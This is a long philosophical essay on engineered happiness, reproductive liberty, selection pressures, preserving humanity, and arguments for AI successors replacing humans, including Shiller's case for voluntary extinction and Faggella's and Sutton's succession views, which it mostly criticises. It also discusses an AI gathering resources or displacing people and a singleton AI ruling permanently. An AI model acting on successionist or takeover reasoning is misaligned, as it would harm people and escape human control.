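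Pearce's own forecast includes a serious loss of liberty. If medicine stops ageing and people keep having children, the Earth will fill up, and he expects the state to control who may reproduce. He considers compulsory long-acting contraception from an early age. These controls would result from longer lives rather than greater happiness, though Pearce wants both.

The market could also bring back castes. In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to Pearce, McCormick objects that genetic engineering is available only to those who can afford it. Pearce expects the price to fall towards zero, as it has for other information-based technologies. Even if he is right, the children of the rich might have a head start of several decades.

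Still, a frightening novel is not enough to justify a ban. IEET's *Who's Afraid of the Brave New World?* argues that liberal societies should normally let couples make their own reproductive choices, unless the state is going to enforce a religious or semi-religious morality. The state in Huxley's novel forbids parenthood altogether, so the novel is a better argument against giving a government or an AI control over these choices than against letting people make them.

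### The freedom to do wrong

An AI might have reason to change people's characters as well as their moods, since one violent person can make many others miserable. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that science is making it easier for a few people to kill very large numbers. They concluded that we should urgently look for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and just.

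John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He quotes Milton's God, who made humanity "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what you had no choice but to do. Laws against murder leave us able to commit it, but a treatment that made murder impossible would remove a freedom that Harris thinks virtue requires. He would rather improve people's reasoning and moral education.

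Persson and Savulescu answered that some people are already so kind that they would never seriously consider murder, and we don't think them less free or less virtuous. If a drug made others equally kind, they would still act for reasons. This is a good reply to Harris for ordinary moral improvement, because someone who has become more sympathetic can still decide whom to help and get it wrong.

In 2012, Savulescu and Persson went further with an imaginary "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts. Whenever someone forms the intention to do something gravely wrong, such as murder, the machine changes their mind without their noticing. It doesn't affect people who would have behaved well anyway. Savulescu and Persson accept that the machine takes some freedom from would-be murderers, but think preventing murder could be worth that loss.

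Mill's principle supports the God Machine more than it supports compulsory happiness, because the machine prevents harm to others. But a murderer stopped by police can know what they did and protest, while the machine's targets can't protest because it has removed the thought they would be protesting about. If whoever runs the machine added political dissent to its list of wrongs, nobody else would be able to protest or even notice the change, including the people supposed to supervise it.

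### What a voluntary programme would have to guarantee

A programme to make people happier could avoid most of these objections, but only if it guaranteed more than signed consent.

- **A real chance to refuse.** If employers preferred cheerful staff, people might accept treatment to keep their jobs. Pearce expects parents' choices to raise the normal mood from one generation to the next, perhaps with some medical paternalism from above, and this would add to the pressure. The law would have to protect people who kept their old moods, as it now protects people with disabilities.
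- **A way back that works.** A right to leave is worth little to someone who can no longer want to. People could agree in advance to return to their old mood for a few weeks every few years, and decide then whether to continue.
- **Independent control.** Neither the seller nor the government should be able to adjust people's moods without their knowledge, and the treatment must leave them able to get angry with both.
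- **Restraint with children.** Until children can decide for themselves, parents should use permanent changes only to prevent severe suffering. They could leave anything beyond that to treatments that the child can later stop.
- **Independence for new minds.** If engineers create minds that are persons, those minds must be able to refuse work, question what they were designed to want and recognise when someone is treating them badly.

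These guarantees would rule out turning people into hedonium, since nobody would be left to change their mind. They would allow a cautious version of Pearce's proposal for humans, though probably a slower one than he would like. They can't cover wild animals, whose suffering he also wants to abolish, because animals can't consent. The closest guide for them is Habermas's approach to young children, which would support relieving agony but not redesigning a whole species to enjoy itself more.

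## What does nature select for, and does that count against engineered happiness?

Even a programme that respected everyone's liberty might strike people as going against nature. They may be predicting that happy beings will lose out to others that multiply faster, or making the moral claim that we ought to leave our natural temperament alone. Some environmentalists object that wild ecosystems have value that doesn't depend on how animals feel. Some people think evolution is heading towards greater intelligence and that we should help it along, whether or not anyone ends up happier.

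### Why selection doesn't aim at happiness

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so a gene that makes animals happier will spread only if happier animals have more surviving offspring. Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes feelings as "vicarious selectors", mechanisms inside an animal that reject a harmful action before it can kill. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes, for example, will spit out a bitter berry that might have poisoned it. Taste is an imperfect guide to danger, since some poisonous fruit is sweet. On this account, feelings exist because of what they make animals do, and the overall pleasantness of a life makes no difference to selection unless it affects reproduction.

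Competition can also spread ways of life that people enjoy less. In many places early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers spread.

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom worries that something similar could happen to advanced minds. Some would use part of their resources for love, humour, art and games, while others would use everything for growth. Such pleasures have sometimes brought people enough benefit to justify the resources they take, because being witty or musical shows others that a person is clever and healthy. Advanced minds might prove their abilities using fewer resources.

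Suppose that everyone can earn 4% a year on what they own. Workers reinvest all of it, so they grow at 4%. Enjoyers spend a quarter of their earnings on enjoying themselves, so they grow at 3%. If enjoyers start with 99% of all resources, then after *t* years the workers' resources divided by the enjoyers' are

(1/99) × (1.04/1.03)ᵗ

| Years | Workers' share | Enjoyers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
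| 250 | 10% | 90% |
| 500 | 56% | 44% |
| 750 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The enjoyers never get poorer, and after 500 years they own more than two million times what they started with. Their shrinking share hurts them only if the workers can outbid them for something scarce, such as energy, or take it by force. Both are plausible, but laws protecting property could prevent the second.

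Leisure is also different from a good mood. A worker who loved every minute of work would still grow at 4%, so the example counts much more against pleasures that use up time or resources than against a higher hedonic set point. Bostrom's essay describes a worse possibility, in which minds hand over more and more functions to specialised software until nothing conscious is left. If feelings add nothing to output, competition gives no reason to keep them, however pleasant they are.

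### Can anyone change what selection favours?

Bostrom's answer is global coordination through a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI. In the example, a singleton could tax a quarter of the workers' earnings, so that both groups grew at 3%. The tax would have to cover everyone, because one untaxed group could start the process again. It would also have to begin while the enjoyers still had enough power to impose it.

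This authority would have to last as long as competition was possible, so it would be much like the permanent regimes that people fear when they worry about lock-in. An agreement only to protect conscious, enjoyable lives would be less dangerous than a government with general powers, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

Pearce hopes that ordinary parents could bring about much of the change instead. BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), the text of one of his talks, predicts that couples choosing between embryos will favour genes for a cheerful temperament, as his informal polls suggest. He also points out that if all parents choose taller children, nobody gains an advantage, whereas every child can benefit from being happier.

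Later research undermines one of his examples. He reports that people with two short copies of a gene that affects serotonin have an 80% chance of depression after three or more bad events in five years, compared with 30% for people with the long version. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues checked this gene and other well-known candidates in very large samples and found no clear evidence for effects of this kind. Parents could still select on many genes with small effects, but each gene would make much less difference.

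A bigger problem is that parents may want success for their children more than happiness. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, asks who would want to give birth to a "low-status depressive 'loser'", which suggests that parents would choose happier children partly for their status. If slightly discontented children earned more, ambitious parents might choose them instead.

Parents' preference for happy children also doesn't determine which families grow fastest. Suppose that 90% of couples choose happy children and have two each, while the other 10% leave it to chance and have four. If children do as their parents did, the second group's descendants will make up 78% of the population after five generations. Pearce calls the likelihood that many people will go on having children in the ordinary way a "powerful argument" against his forecast. He replies that once medicine has stopped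 ageing, ordinary reproduction can't continue for more than a few generations. But he expects the state to enforce that limit, so his alternative to global coordination would also require a good deal of coordination.

### Would AIs compete like animals?

Heylighen thinks that fears of AI wanting to dominate us rest on a false comparison with animals. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and their ancestors had to compete for food and mates. An AI does neither, and if its power fails, it stops and doesn't try to restore it. People select AI systems for being useful, so he expects them to flatter us rather than fight us. He says they have "acquired preferences" but no values of their own.

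*The Selfish Machine* similarly compares the development of AI to domestication, in which breeders choose docile animals. But it accepts that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

This is a good explanation of why animals fight, but it is weaker as a reassurance about AI. An AI with no interest in its own survival may still need to stay running and gather resources to finish its job. Bostrom's problem doesn't require selfish AIs either. Obedient AIs could produce the same result if rival companies own them and the companies that spend least on anyone's enjoyment grow fastest.

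Heylighen also denies that today's AI systems can feel anything, because nothing that happens to them helps or threatens a life they are trying to maintain. If feeling always requires a living process of this kind, hedonium made from computers would be worthless, and Pearce would be right to work with living brains. But the history of feeling on Earth can't establish this by itself, just as the fact that only animals flew before people built aircraft didn't show that flight requires an animal.

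### Is the natural temperament the right one?

Even if happy beings could compete perfectly well, someone might object that our moods are natural and that we ought not to tamper with them. David Hume thought that "nothing can be more unphilosophical" than to identify virtue with what is natural, and in *A treatise of human nature* (1739–40) he considers three meanings of the word. If "natural" means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality, because both are rare. If it means "not artificial", neither virtue nor vice is natural, because people act with a purpose in both cases.

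Mill, in *On Nature* (1874), distinguishes two meanings of "nature". In the first, nature is everything that happens, so nobody can help following it. Eating dinner, swallowing poison and editing a gene all obey its laws. In the second, nature is whatever happens without human intervention. Following it would then mean giving up ploughs, lightning rods and umbrellas, and imitating something that kills every living creature, often after long torture. Mill applies the same argument to human character, and says our duty towards our own nature is "not to follow but to amend it".

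Hume and Mill show that we can't infer that something is right because it is natural, but that doesn't make changing people's moods wise. *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) tries to preserve what is true in the idea that nature knows best. The human body is very complicated and its parts have evolved together, so anyone who proposes an improvement should be able to explain why evolution hasn't already made it. This is easy to explain for happiness, because evolution never selected for it. But engineers can't work out from this which parts of anxiety or low mood they can safely remove.

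### The reversal test

People may also favour our present temperament because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives an example of this kind of bias. Researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a very reliable supply, 60% chose to keep it and about 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58% chose to keep their service and about 6% chose the more reliable one.

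Their test for the bias applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. Someone who thinks that raising it and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall should explain why the present level is better than those nearby. Only a few of the possible levels can be better than all those near them, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one. Anyone who can't give such an explanation has reason to suspect bias.

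Bostrom and Ord use the test on intelligence, but it applies equally well to mood. Hardly anyone would support putting a chemical in the water to make everybody slightly gloomier, so people who also oppose making everybody slightly more cheerful need a reason. They might appeal to evolution, which is a sensible reason to think our hearts are the right size for our bodies. Bostrom and Ord would accept this answer only if the trait serves the same function now as it did in the Stone Age, with the same drawbacks, if evolution had time to find the best level, and if what was good for reproduction is also good for us. The last condition surely doesn't hold for mood.

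Opponents could say instead that the change itself would be too costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord have a second test for this objection, which also adapts easily to mood. Suppose a pollutant has made everyone a little gloomier, and doctors have restored our usual mood with a safe, permanent gene therapy. Years later the pollutant starts to disappear, which will make people more cheerful than ever before. If it seems absurd to put the pollutant back to prevent this, then being slightly more cheerful than we are now can't be so bad.

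The tests don't support everything Pearce wants. Bostrom and Ord admit that their argument is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. So it might favour moving people from +2 to +4 on Pearce's scale but have little bearing on +70. The tests also cover only consequences, so a person who objects to both the gloomy water and the cheerful water because nobody asked for either is not showing bias.

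### The value of wild nature

Mill saw animals as "divided, with scarcely an exception, into devourers and devoured", and thought it would be wicked to copy such an arrangement. Some environmentalists still think it is worth protecting. In *Animal Liberation* (1980), the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott contrasts animal liberationists, who care about each creature that can suffer, with the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who cared about the integrity, stability and beauty of the whole community of living things, including its soils and waters. Leopold worried about eroded hillsides and vanishing species but apparently not about battery hens, and he hunted all his life.

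Callicott sided with Leopold. The philosopher Dale Jamieson quotes him as writing that some bacteria may be more valuable to the economy of nature than dogs, and so deserve more respect. In another passage, quoted by the blogger KBJ (2009), Callicott says that animals on factory farms suffer no more than wild animals, which endure hunger, cold, disease and predators. He concludes that the distinctive wrong of factory farms is turning living processes into mechanical ones, not causing pain.

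The economist Yew-Kwang Ng drew nearly the opposite lesson from the suffering of wild animals. In 1995 he proposed a new science, welfare biology, to study which animals have feelings, whether their lives are good on balance, and how people could improve them. He was pessimistic because most species have far more young than can survive. If a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her lifetime and the population stays level, about two of them will live to breed. Suppose that each survivor's life is worth +100 and each early death −1. The total is then

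2 × 100 − 1,998 × 1 = −1,798

But if a tadpole barely feels anything, and each early death counts for only −0.05, the total is about +100. Nobody has measured these numbers. Ng's original model implied that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in it. The corrected model leaves the question open.

Pearce doesn't think we need to show that suffering outweighs happiness in nature before we act. In his 2008 talk, he mentions redesigning ecosystems, giving wild animals long-acting contraceptives and eventually rewriting the genome of every vertebrate. He admits that only a worldwide project could do this. Elsewhere he proposes altering predators so that they no longer hunt.

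Leopold's own experience shows the risk of removing predators. As a young man he shot wolves, thinking fewer wolves would mean more deer, and later saw deer strip mountains bare and then starve. Pearce would use contraception to limit the number of deer. Suppose this works. The wolves eat meat grown in factories, the deer live out their lives, and the forest has as many species as before. On Ng's approach this is a great improvement. A follower of Leopold can say that the place is no longer wild, because it depends on permanent management and the wolves have become something like pets.

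That does seem to be a loss, but it is much harder to believe that it outweighs the agony of every deer that wolves would otherwise have eaten alive. We wouldn't leave a child to a wolf for the sake of the forest, and a deer's pain may not be so different from the child's, even if its life matters less. Callicott later rejected many of the conclusions of his 1980 paper. A person can value wild places for their own sake and still think that suffering on this scale is a reason to act.

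The practical doubts are more serious, because nobody understands ecosystems well enough to redesign one. Smaller measures don't require that understanding. For decades European governments have dropped baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes, which has eliminated the disease from wild animals in much of western Europe. They did it mainly to protect people and their pets, but it has also spared many foxes a horrible death without stopping them from hunting.

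### Does evolution give us a direction to follow?

Some people who would welcome AI successors see them as the next step in cosmic evolution, from atoms to cells to brains to machines. They conclude that we have a duty to help, even if intelligence replaces happiness or replaces us.

The trend toward complexity is doubtful. Bacteria still outweigh all animals combined, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors, such as tapeworms, which have no gut. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the growth of complexity to a drunk staggering between a wall and a gutter. The drunk ends up in the gutter without aiming for it, because the wall blocks him on the other side. Likewise, life began about as simple as it could be, so random change was bound to produce some more complex creatures, even if nothing was pushing it in that direction.

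Even if evolution has a trend, that alone doesn't give us a duty to advance it. Physics has a better established trend, towards a universe where nothing can live or think, and nobody infers that we have a duty to waste energy and bring that state about sooner. Believers in cosmic evolution therefore have to explain why their trend is different. If they answer that intelligence is valuable, that value is their reason, and it would be just as good a reason if evolution were leading away from intelligence.

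They might reply that the trend reveals a purpose. Mill answered a religious version of this idea. If Providence is all-powerful, it intends everything that happens and doesn't need our help. If its power is limited, some things happen that it didn't intend, so we can discover its aims only by asking what would be good. The same argument applies to a cosmic purpose. If greater intelligence is inevitable, nobody has to help bring it about, and if it isn't, we have to decide whether we want it.

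A trend can still be useful evidence about what will happen. If competition favours intelligence over happiness, people who care about happiness have a reason to resist that trend, and they should find out early enough to do so.

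## Should humanity be preserved for its own sake?

Evolution doesn't create a duty to keep humanity going, and machines may one day get far more happiness than we do from the same resources. People who still want humanity to survive can argue that it is worth preserving for its own sake, though they don't all want to preserve the same thing.

### Four things that could survive

"Preserving humanity" can mean keeping living people alive, continuing the species *Homo sapiens*, continuing human culture, or leaving humans in control of the future. Some of these are possible without the others. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, but nobody could write a song or run a country. In another of her cases, everyone uploads their mind from their brain to a computer. The uploads could go on making art and discoveries after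 the last human body had died.

| What happens | Living people | Species | Culture | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills most people, and the survivors rebuild | Mostly lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A virus removes everyone's ability to reason | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Everyone uploads their mind | Disputed | Lost | Kept | Disputed |
| A kindly AI governs for ever | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
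| People stop having children, and machines carry on our arts and sciences | Kept until they die naturally | Lost | Kept | Lost |

Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would include any new kind of moral agent that we gave rise to. On either definition, humanity would survive even if sufficiently wise machines replaced every human being. Finneron-Burns prefers a definition that requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. This is closer to what most people mean, but it oddly implies that if everyone's life became wretched, humanity would have ended even though people were still alive.

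### The claims of people now alive

People now alive have a right not to be killed. If rights limit what anyone may do for the greater good, no amount of machine happiness would justify killing them. People also have a claim not to be displaced, since an AI that bought up all the farmland and energy could end the human race without attacking anyone.

These claims don't account for everything that seems terrible about extinction. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Unlike in an extinction, other people will outlive them, but the rights of the living don't explain why that matters.

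These claims also don't rule out a slow decline. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. A population of 8 billion would die out after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, and this could happen without violating anyone's rights. Some people would be sad to have no grandchildren, but they have no right to make their children become parents.

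The decline does have to be voluntary. If couples want children but can't afford a home because machines have outbid them, the machines are displacing them slowly. But anyone who objects to a decline that people freely choose must value something besides the people alive at the time.

### Taking our own side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his essay "The Human Prejudice" that we may favour human beings simply because they are human. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains that Williams claimed only that human beings matter more to us. He didn't claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thought there was no such point of view. We already treat "it's a human being" as a reason. For example, if we hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, we send in firefighters without asking how intelligent the person is.

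Critics call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism. "She's white" is a terrible reason to rescue one person before another, and they ask why "she's human" is any better. Williams replied that the critics' own values have no firmer basis. The utilitarian Peter Singer, for example, would appeal to properties such as self-awareness. If these matter because we care about them, then being human matters for the same reason, since we care about that too. Williams thought that if Singer says they matter whether or not we care about them, he must imagine that they matter to the universe itself.

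This reply is too quick. Ned Hettinger, in his teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice”*, takes the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics, which doesn't require that suffering matter to the universe. He also asks which group loyalties are acceptable, and why loyalty to humans should need no justification. A racist can say that his own race matters more to him. Williams noted that racists usually defend their prejudice with false claims about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans tend to offer no further reason. But a racist could also stop offering reasons, as Julian Savulescu points out, and that wouldn't make his racism any better.

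A stronger defence limits what loyalty can justify. Parents may rescue their own child from a fire first, but they may not take a kidney from the neighbours' child to save their own. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify defending ourselves without justifying cruelty to animals or conscious machines. Williams himself wanted people to extend their sympathy to other animals.

Williams tested his view by imagining wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better if they removed some of our prejudices and cultural habits, or removed us altogether. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). Singer answered that he would side with whoever does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find our removal necessary to avoid much greater injustice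 and misery, but he would accept that judgment if it came. Savulescu allowed that humans could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this doesn't show that resistance would be morally justified, which was what Williams had asked.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines more advanced aliens who plan to kill us for Earth's resources. He compares us to Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out, and thinks it would be very strange to call that preference racist. The comparison supports Williams, because Native Americans could defend themselves without believing that the colonists mattered less. Any group may refuse to let another destroy it, including the aliens if we attacked them.

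Loyalty to humanity does not always justify putting humans first. If a billion alien refugees would die unless we shared the Earth, "we are human" would be a poor reason to turn them away. But we may resist benevolent aliens who have no such need and merely expect the world to be better without us, even if they are right.

The argument is less useful for protecting the biological species. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species can't be what matters. Grau answers that the everyday idea of a human being isn't biological, and that the silicon people would count as human. That is a fair answer, but it means that machines that had grown up among us and lived as we do might eventually count as human too.

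### Keeping what already exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He thought we sometimes value a thing as the particular thing it is, and sometimes because of its special relation to us. A widow may have both reasons for refusing to exchange her wedding ring for a finer one. Cohen also thought we should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything to our wishes. He objected that utilitarians treat valuable things as mere containers of value, which we may replace whenever something else would contain more. An AI that replaced humanity with somewhat happier beings would treat us this way.

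Cohen's bias is not absolute (*Finding Oneself in the Other*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), so a large enough improvement could presumably outweigh it. He declined to say how large, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him telling readers not to expect an account of how far this truth should give way to others. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) describes the view as giving a reason to keep things even when the replacement would be "somewhat" more valuable.

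Suppose we keep a thing worth *v* unless its replacement would be worth more than *kv*. If *k* is 2 and humanity is worth 100, we would refuse successors worth 150 but accept successors worth 250. In the earlier example, blissful minds got 500 times as much pleasure as humans from the same power, so *k* would have to be at least 500 to protect us from a hedonist AI. A superintelligence that kept improving its designs might find successors good enough to pass any fixed *k*. We could say that no improvement is large enough, but then we could never demolish a handsome old house to build a hospital.

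The case for preserving humanity depends largely on how we measure the sacrifice. As with Bostrom's compromise of leaving us the Milky Way, an AI that spared humanity would give up only a tiny share of everything it could build. A conservative who measures the sacrifice as a share could protect humanity while giving up almost nothing, but one who compares humans directly with their replacements would need an enormous bias toward humans to justify keeping them.

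Some philosophers doubt that we need Cohen's principle. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. An old cathedral would then be worth more than a perfect replica. Humanity's long past would add to its value too, but enough bliss could outweigh that addition. Quigley's explanation is that we become attached to things and it hurts to lose them. This gives us a reason to protect humanity only while somebody is attached to it, and if humanity declined peacefully, nobody would be left to feel the loss after the last person died.

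### Do we need people after us?

In *The Afterlife* (2012), Samuel Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He expects you would be deeply dismayed, without first weighing the future happiness lost against the suffering prevented. Much of what you do might also seem less worthwhile. Cancer researchers, for instance, carry on knowing that a cure may come only after their deaths, but they might well lose heart if they knew that nobody would be around to benefit. Scheffler concludes that in some ways the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

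The asteroid also kills everyone you love, which could explain most of the dismay. Scheffler therefore uses a second scenario, in which people become infertile and humanity is about to die out (*The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Bioethics Today). Nobody has to die early, but he still expects many of our activities to lose their value for us. If he is right, we have reason to worry even about a peaceful decline.

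Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, replied that people would still care about whatever they value for its own sake, such as painting a marvellous picture. Both philosophers are guessing how people would react, and reactions would surely vary. People also study cancer even though they know humanity will die out eventually. So Scheffler's argument may only give us a reason to want humanity to survive for the next few centuries. But people living then will presumably have long projects of their own and the same reason to want successors.

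Machines could replace some of those successors, such as our audiences and colleagues, but not the people whose needs gave some of our work its point. Scheffler says that we want the future to feel "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. He says that those who come after us needn't be our biological descendants, and thinks it matters more that they share our values. A composer might therefore be content with an audience of machines that loved her music, but a cancer researcher wouldn't be content with machine successors, because machines don't get cancer.

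Scheffler himself has humans in mind. IEET quotes his remark that we understand a life as having a place in "an ongoing human history". In *Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler, 2018), he argues that love, reciprocity and our attachment to what we value give us reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue. These reasons favour human heirs as long as our attachments are to human beings and their ways of life. Someone who loved a machine as a daughter would have similar reasons to want machines to continue.

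In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it does for anyone. On his view, the right response is to sustain humanity, which is different from creating as many happy lives as possible. If only the number of happy lives mattered, it would be just as good for a trillion people to live at once and then die out as for the same number to live over a million years.

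Frick says we can cherish something without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns agrees about the Great Sphinx, but she points out that humans die. That makes humanity more like a forest, which disappears unless new trees replace the old ones. This doesn't refute Frick, since someone who loves a forest needs only enough new trees to keep it going.

The more serious difficulty is that Frick bases humanity's special value on its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and a sense of history. If machines had all of these, they might have the same value. Frick could reply that we should cherish humanity itself and not just its capacities, just as we don't replace a friend when we meet someone wittier. But then he needs something like Cohen's bias, and has to say how much better the machines would have to be to outweigh it.

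### Wanting human descendants

Some people want humanity to continue but don't claim that it has any special value. In the forum post *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to do this to humanity.

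She accepts very gradual change in humanity if each generation descends from the one before and has its approval. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. They aren't the chimps' descendants, however admirable they are.

Panickssery says her preference for human descendants is biologically hardwired. One commenter replies that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that being instinctive doesn't justify a preference. But people who think carefully about their love for their families usually keep it, and wanting human descendants doesn't require hurting anyone. It might still conflict with other things people want, such as more happiness in minds of every kind.

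People don't have to prove a preference correct to hold it, but an AI that acts for everyone needs a further reason to put one person's preference ahead of other people's. Panickssery wouldn't expect others to prefer her family to their own, but she expects most people to share her wish for the species to continue. If they do, any procedure based on people's stated preferences should give that wish a lot of weight.

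The same procedure could also weaken her case. Another commenter suggests that most people might, on reflection, come to see deliberately having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse. If they did, Panickssery could still prefer ordinary human descendants, but she could no longer appeal to what most people want.

### Which kind of preservation each argument supports

| Argument | What it supports best | What it could still allow |
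|---|---|---|
| Claims of people now alive | Protecting individuals from violence and displacement | Extinction through freely chosen childlessness |
| Loyalty to our own side | A human community's right to defend itself | Machines joining that community |
| Bias towards existing value | Keeping today's people, species and cultures | Replacement by something vastly better |
| Dependence of our projects on successors | Continuing our culture, and helping those whose needs we work for | Non-human heirs for many projects |
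| Final value of humanity | A flourishing civilisation that remembers its past | Non-human heirs, if its capacities are what matter |
| Preference for human descendants | The human line, including whatever it gradually chooses to become | Its end, if people stop wanting it to continue |

The arguments for preserving humanity give the least support to keeping humans in control. The argument from loyalty comes closest, since a community that may resist its own destruction may also resist foreign rule. But that would justify only humans governing themselves, not ruling over digital minds.

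## Should we create successors more intelligent or happier than ourselves?

Non-human heirs would satisfy some arguments for preserving humanity, as long as they carried on what we value. Some people who want to create such heirs would build separate AIs to take our place. Others want people to change themselves, through implants, gene editing or mind uploading, until their descendants are no longer human. A more cautious plan is to prepare AI heirs but use them only if humanity is already doomed.

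Sigal Samuel heard the first two plans over cocktails after the "Worthy Successor" symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, according to Vox. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then direct its own evolution and ours, although he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would therefore in some sense live on. But books also preserve human writing, and few people would say that humanity had survived if only its books remained.

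### Shiller's argument for making way

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) sets out the case for separate AIs.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds with every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our faults, such as cruelty, impossible desires and bodies that decay.
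3. These minds could therefore have much better lives than ours, and would use land, energy and materials more efficiently.
4. Resources are limited, so whatever supports humans cannot also support artificial minds.
5. When a fairly small sacrifice by us would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even if this changes who will exist.
6. So once such minds are possible, we should bring about the extinction of the human race and leave its resources to them.

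Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He wouldn't stop anyone from having natural children. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

Shiller begins his defence of the fifth premise with climate change. Most of us think it wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain, even though, as in Parfit's non-identity problem, the victims would not otherwise have existed. In such cases we can only choose between a better-off group of future people and a worse-off one. Shiller argues that it makes little difference whether we describe choosing the worse-off group as harming the future or as failing to benefit it, so if the first is wrong, we have a similar reason to avoid the second.

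That is a good argument, but its premise applies only when we would lose little. Shiller mainly considers whether the last generations would live in comfort. But many people want grandchildren, and if Scheffler is right, much of what they do would lose its point without human successors. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. Even if he is right, giving up something we are attached to is still a loss to us.

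The argument also supports less than extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth can support either 8 billion humans with 50 units of well-being each or 80 billion artificial minds with 90 each. Replacing everyone raises the total from 400 billion to 7,200 billion. If humans keep 1% of the resources, the total is

0.99 × 7,200 + 0.01 × 400 = 7,132 billion

which is less than 1% below the maximum, and 80 million people are still alive. Removing them would not greatly improve anything, so the fifth premise gives no reason to do it. Shiller himself says that keeping a token number of humans would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal. A strict maximiser would still want the last 1%, but his principle doesn't tell us to maximise.

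He answers three other objections.

- **Imperfection makes lives better.** Designers could then include the right amount of it. It would be a strange piece of luck if cancer, rashness and the usual human lifespan happened to be ideal.
- **We could perfect humans instead.** Human bodies are hard to repair, and they need a lot of food and space.
- **Humans add to the world's diversity.** Humans share one kind of body and have similar goals, so artificial minds could be much more varied.

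The reply about bodies is the weakest, because it doesn't apply to uploaded people, who would need no farmland. If uploading works, people could keep their memories and relationships and still use resources efficiently. Anyone who accepts Shiller's first premise, that we can artificially reproduce whatever matters in a natural mind, has some reason to think uploading would work.

### What would make a successor worthy?

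Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, founded a market research firm, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. His worthy successor would be more capable and intelligent than we are. Vox reports that he also compared consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. He didn't want to tie our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

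An AI could be far more capable than us without being conscious. Capability is also a poor thing to maximise by itself, since a machine could use it for almost anything. On Faggella's account, a successor's worth therefore has to depend mainly on its experiences and moral value, and people who disagree about which experiences are good will disagree about which successors are worthy. His image of a flame passing between torches is also a better argument for creating conscious AIs than for letting them replace us, since a flame can spread to a new torch while the old one keeps burning.

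Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, thinks a succession is inevitable, in which power passes to AIs or AI-enhanced humans. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run. He expects that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

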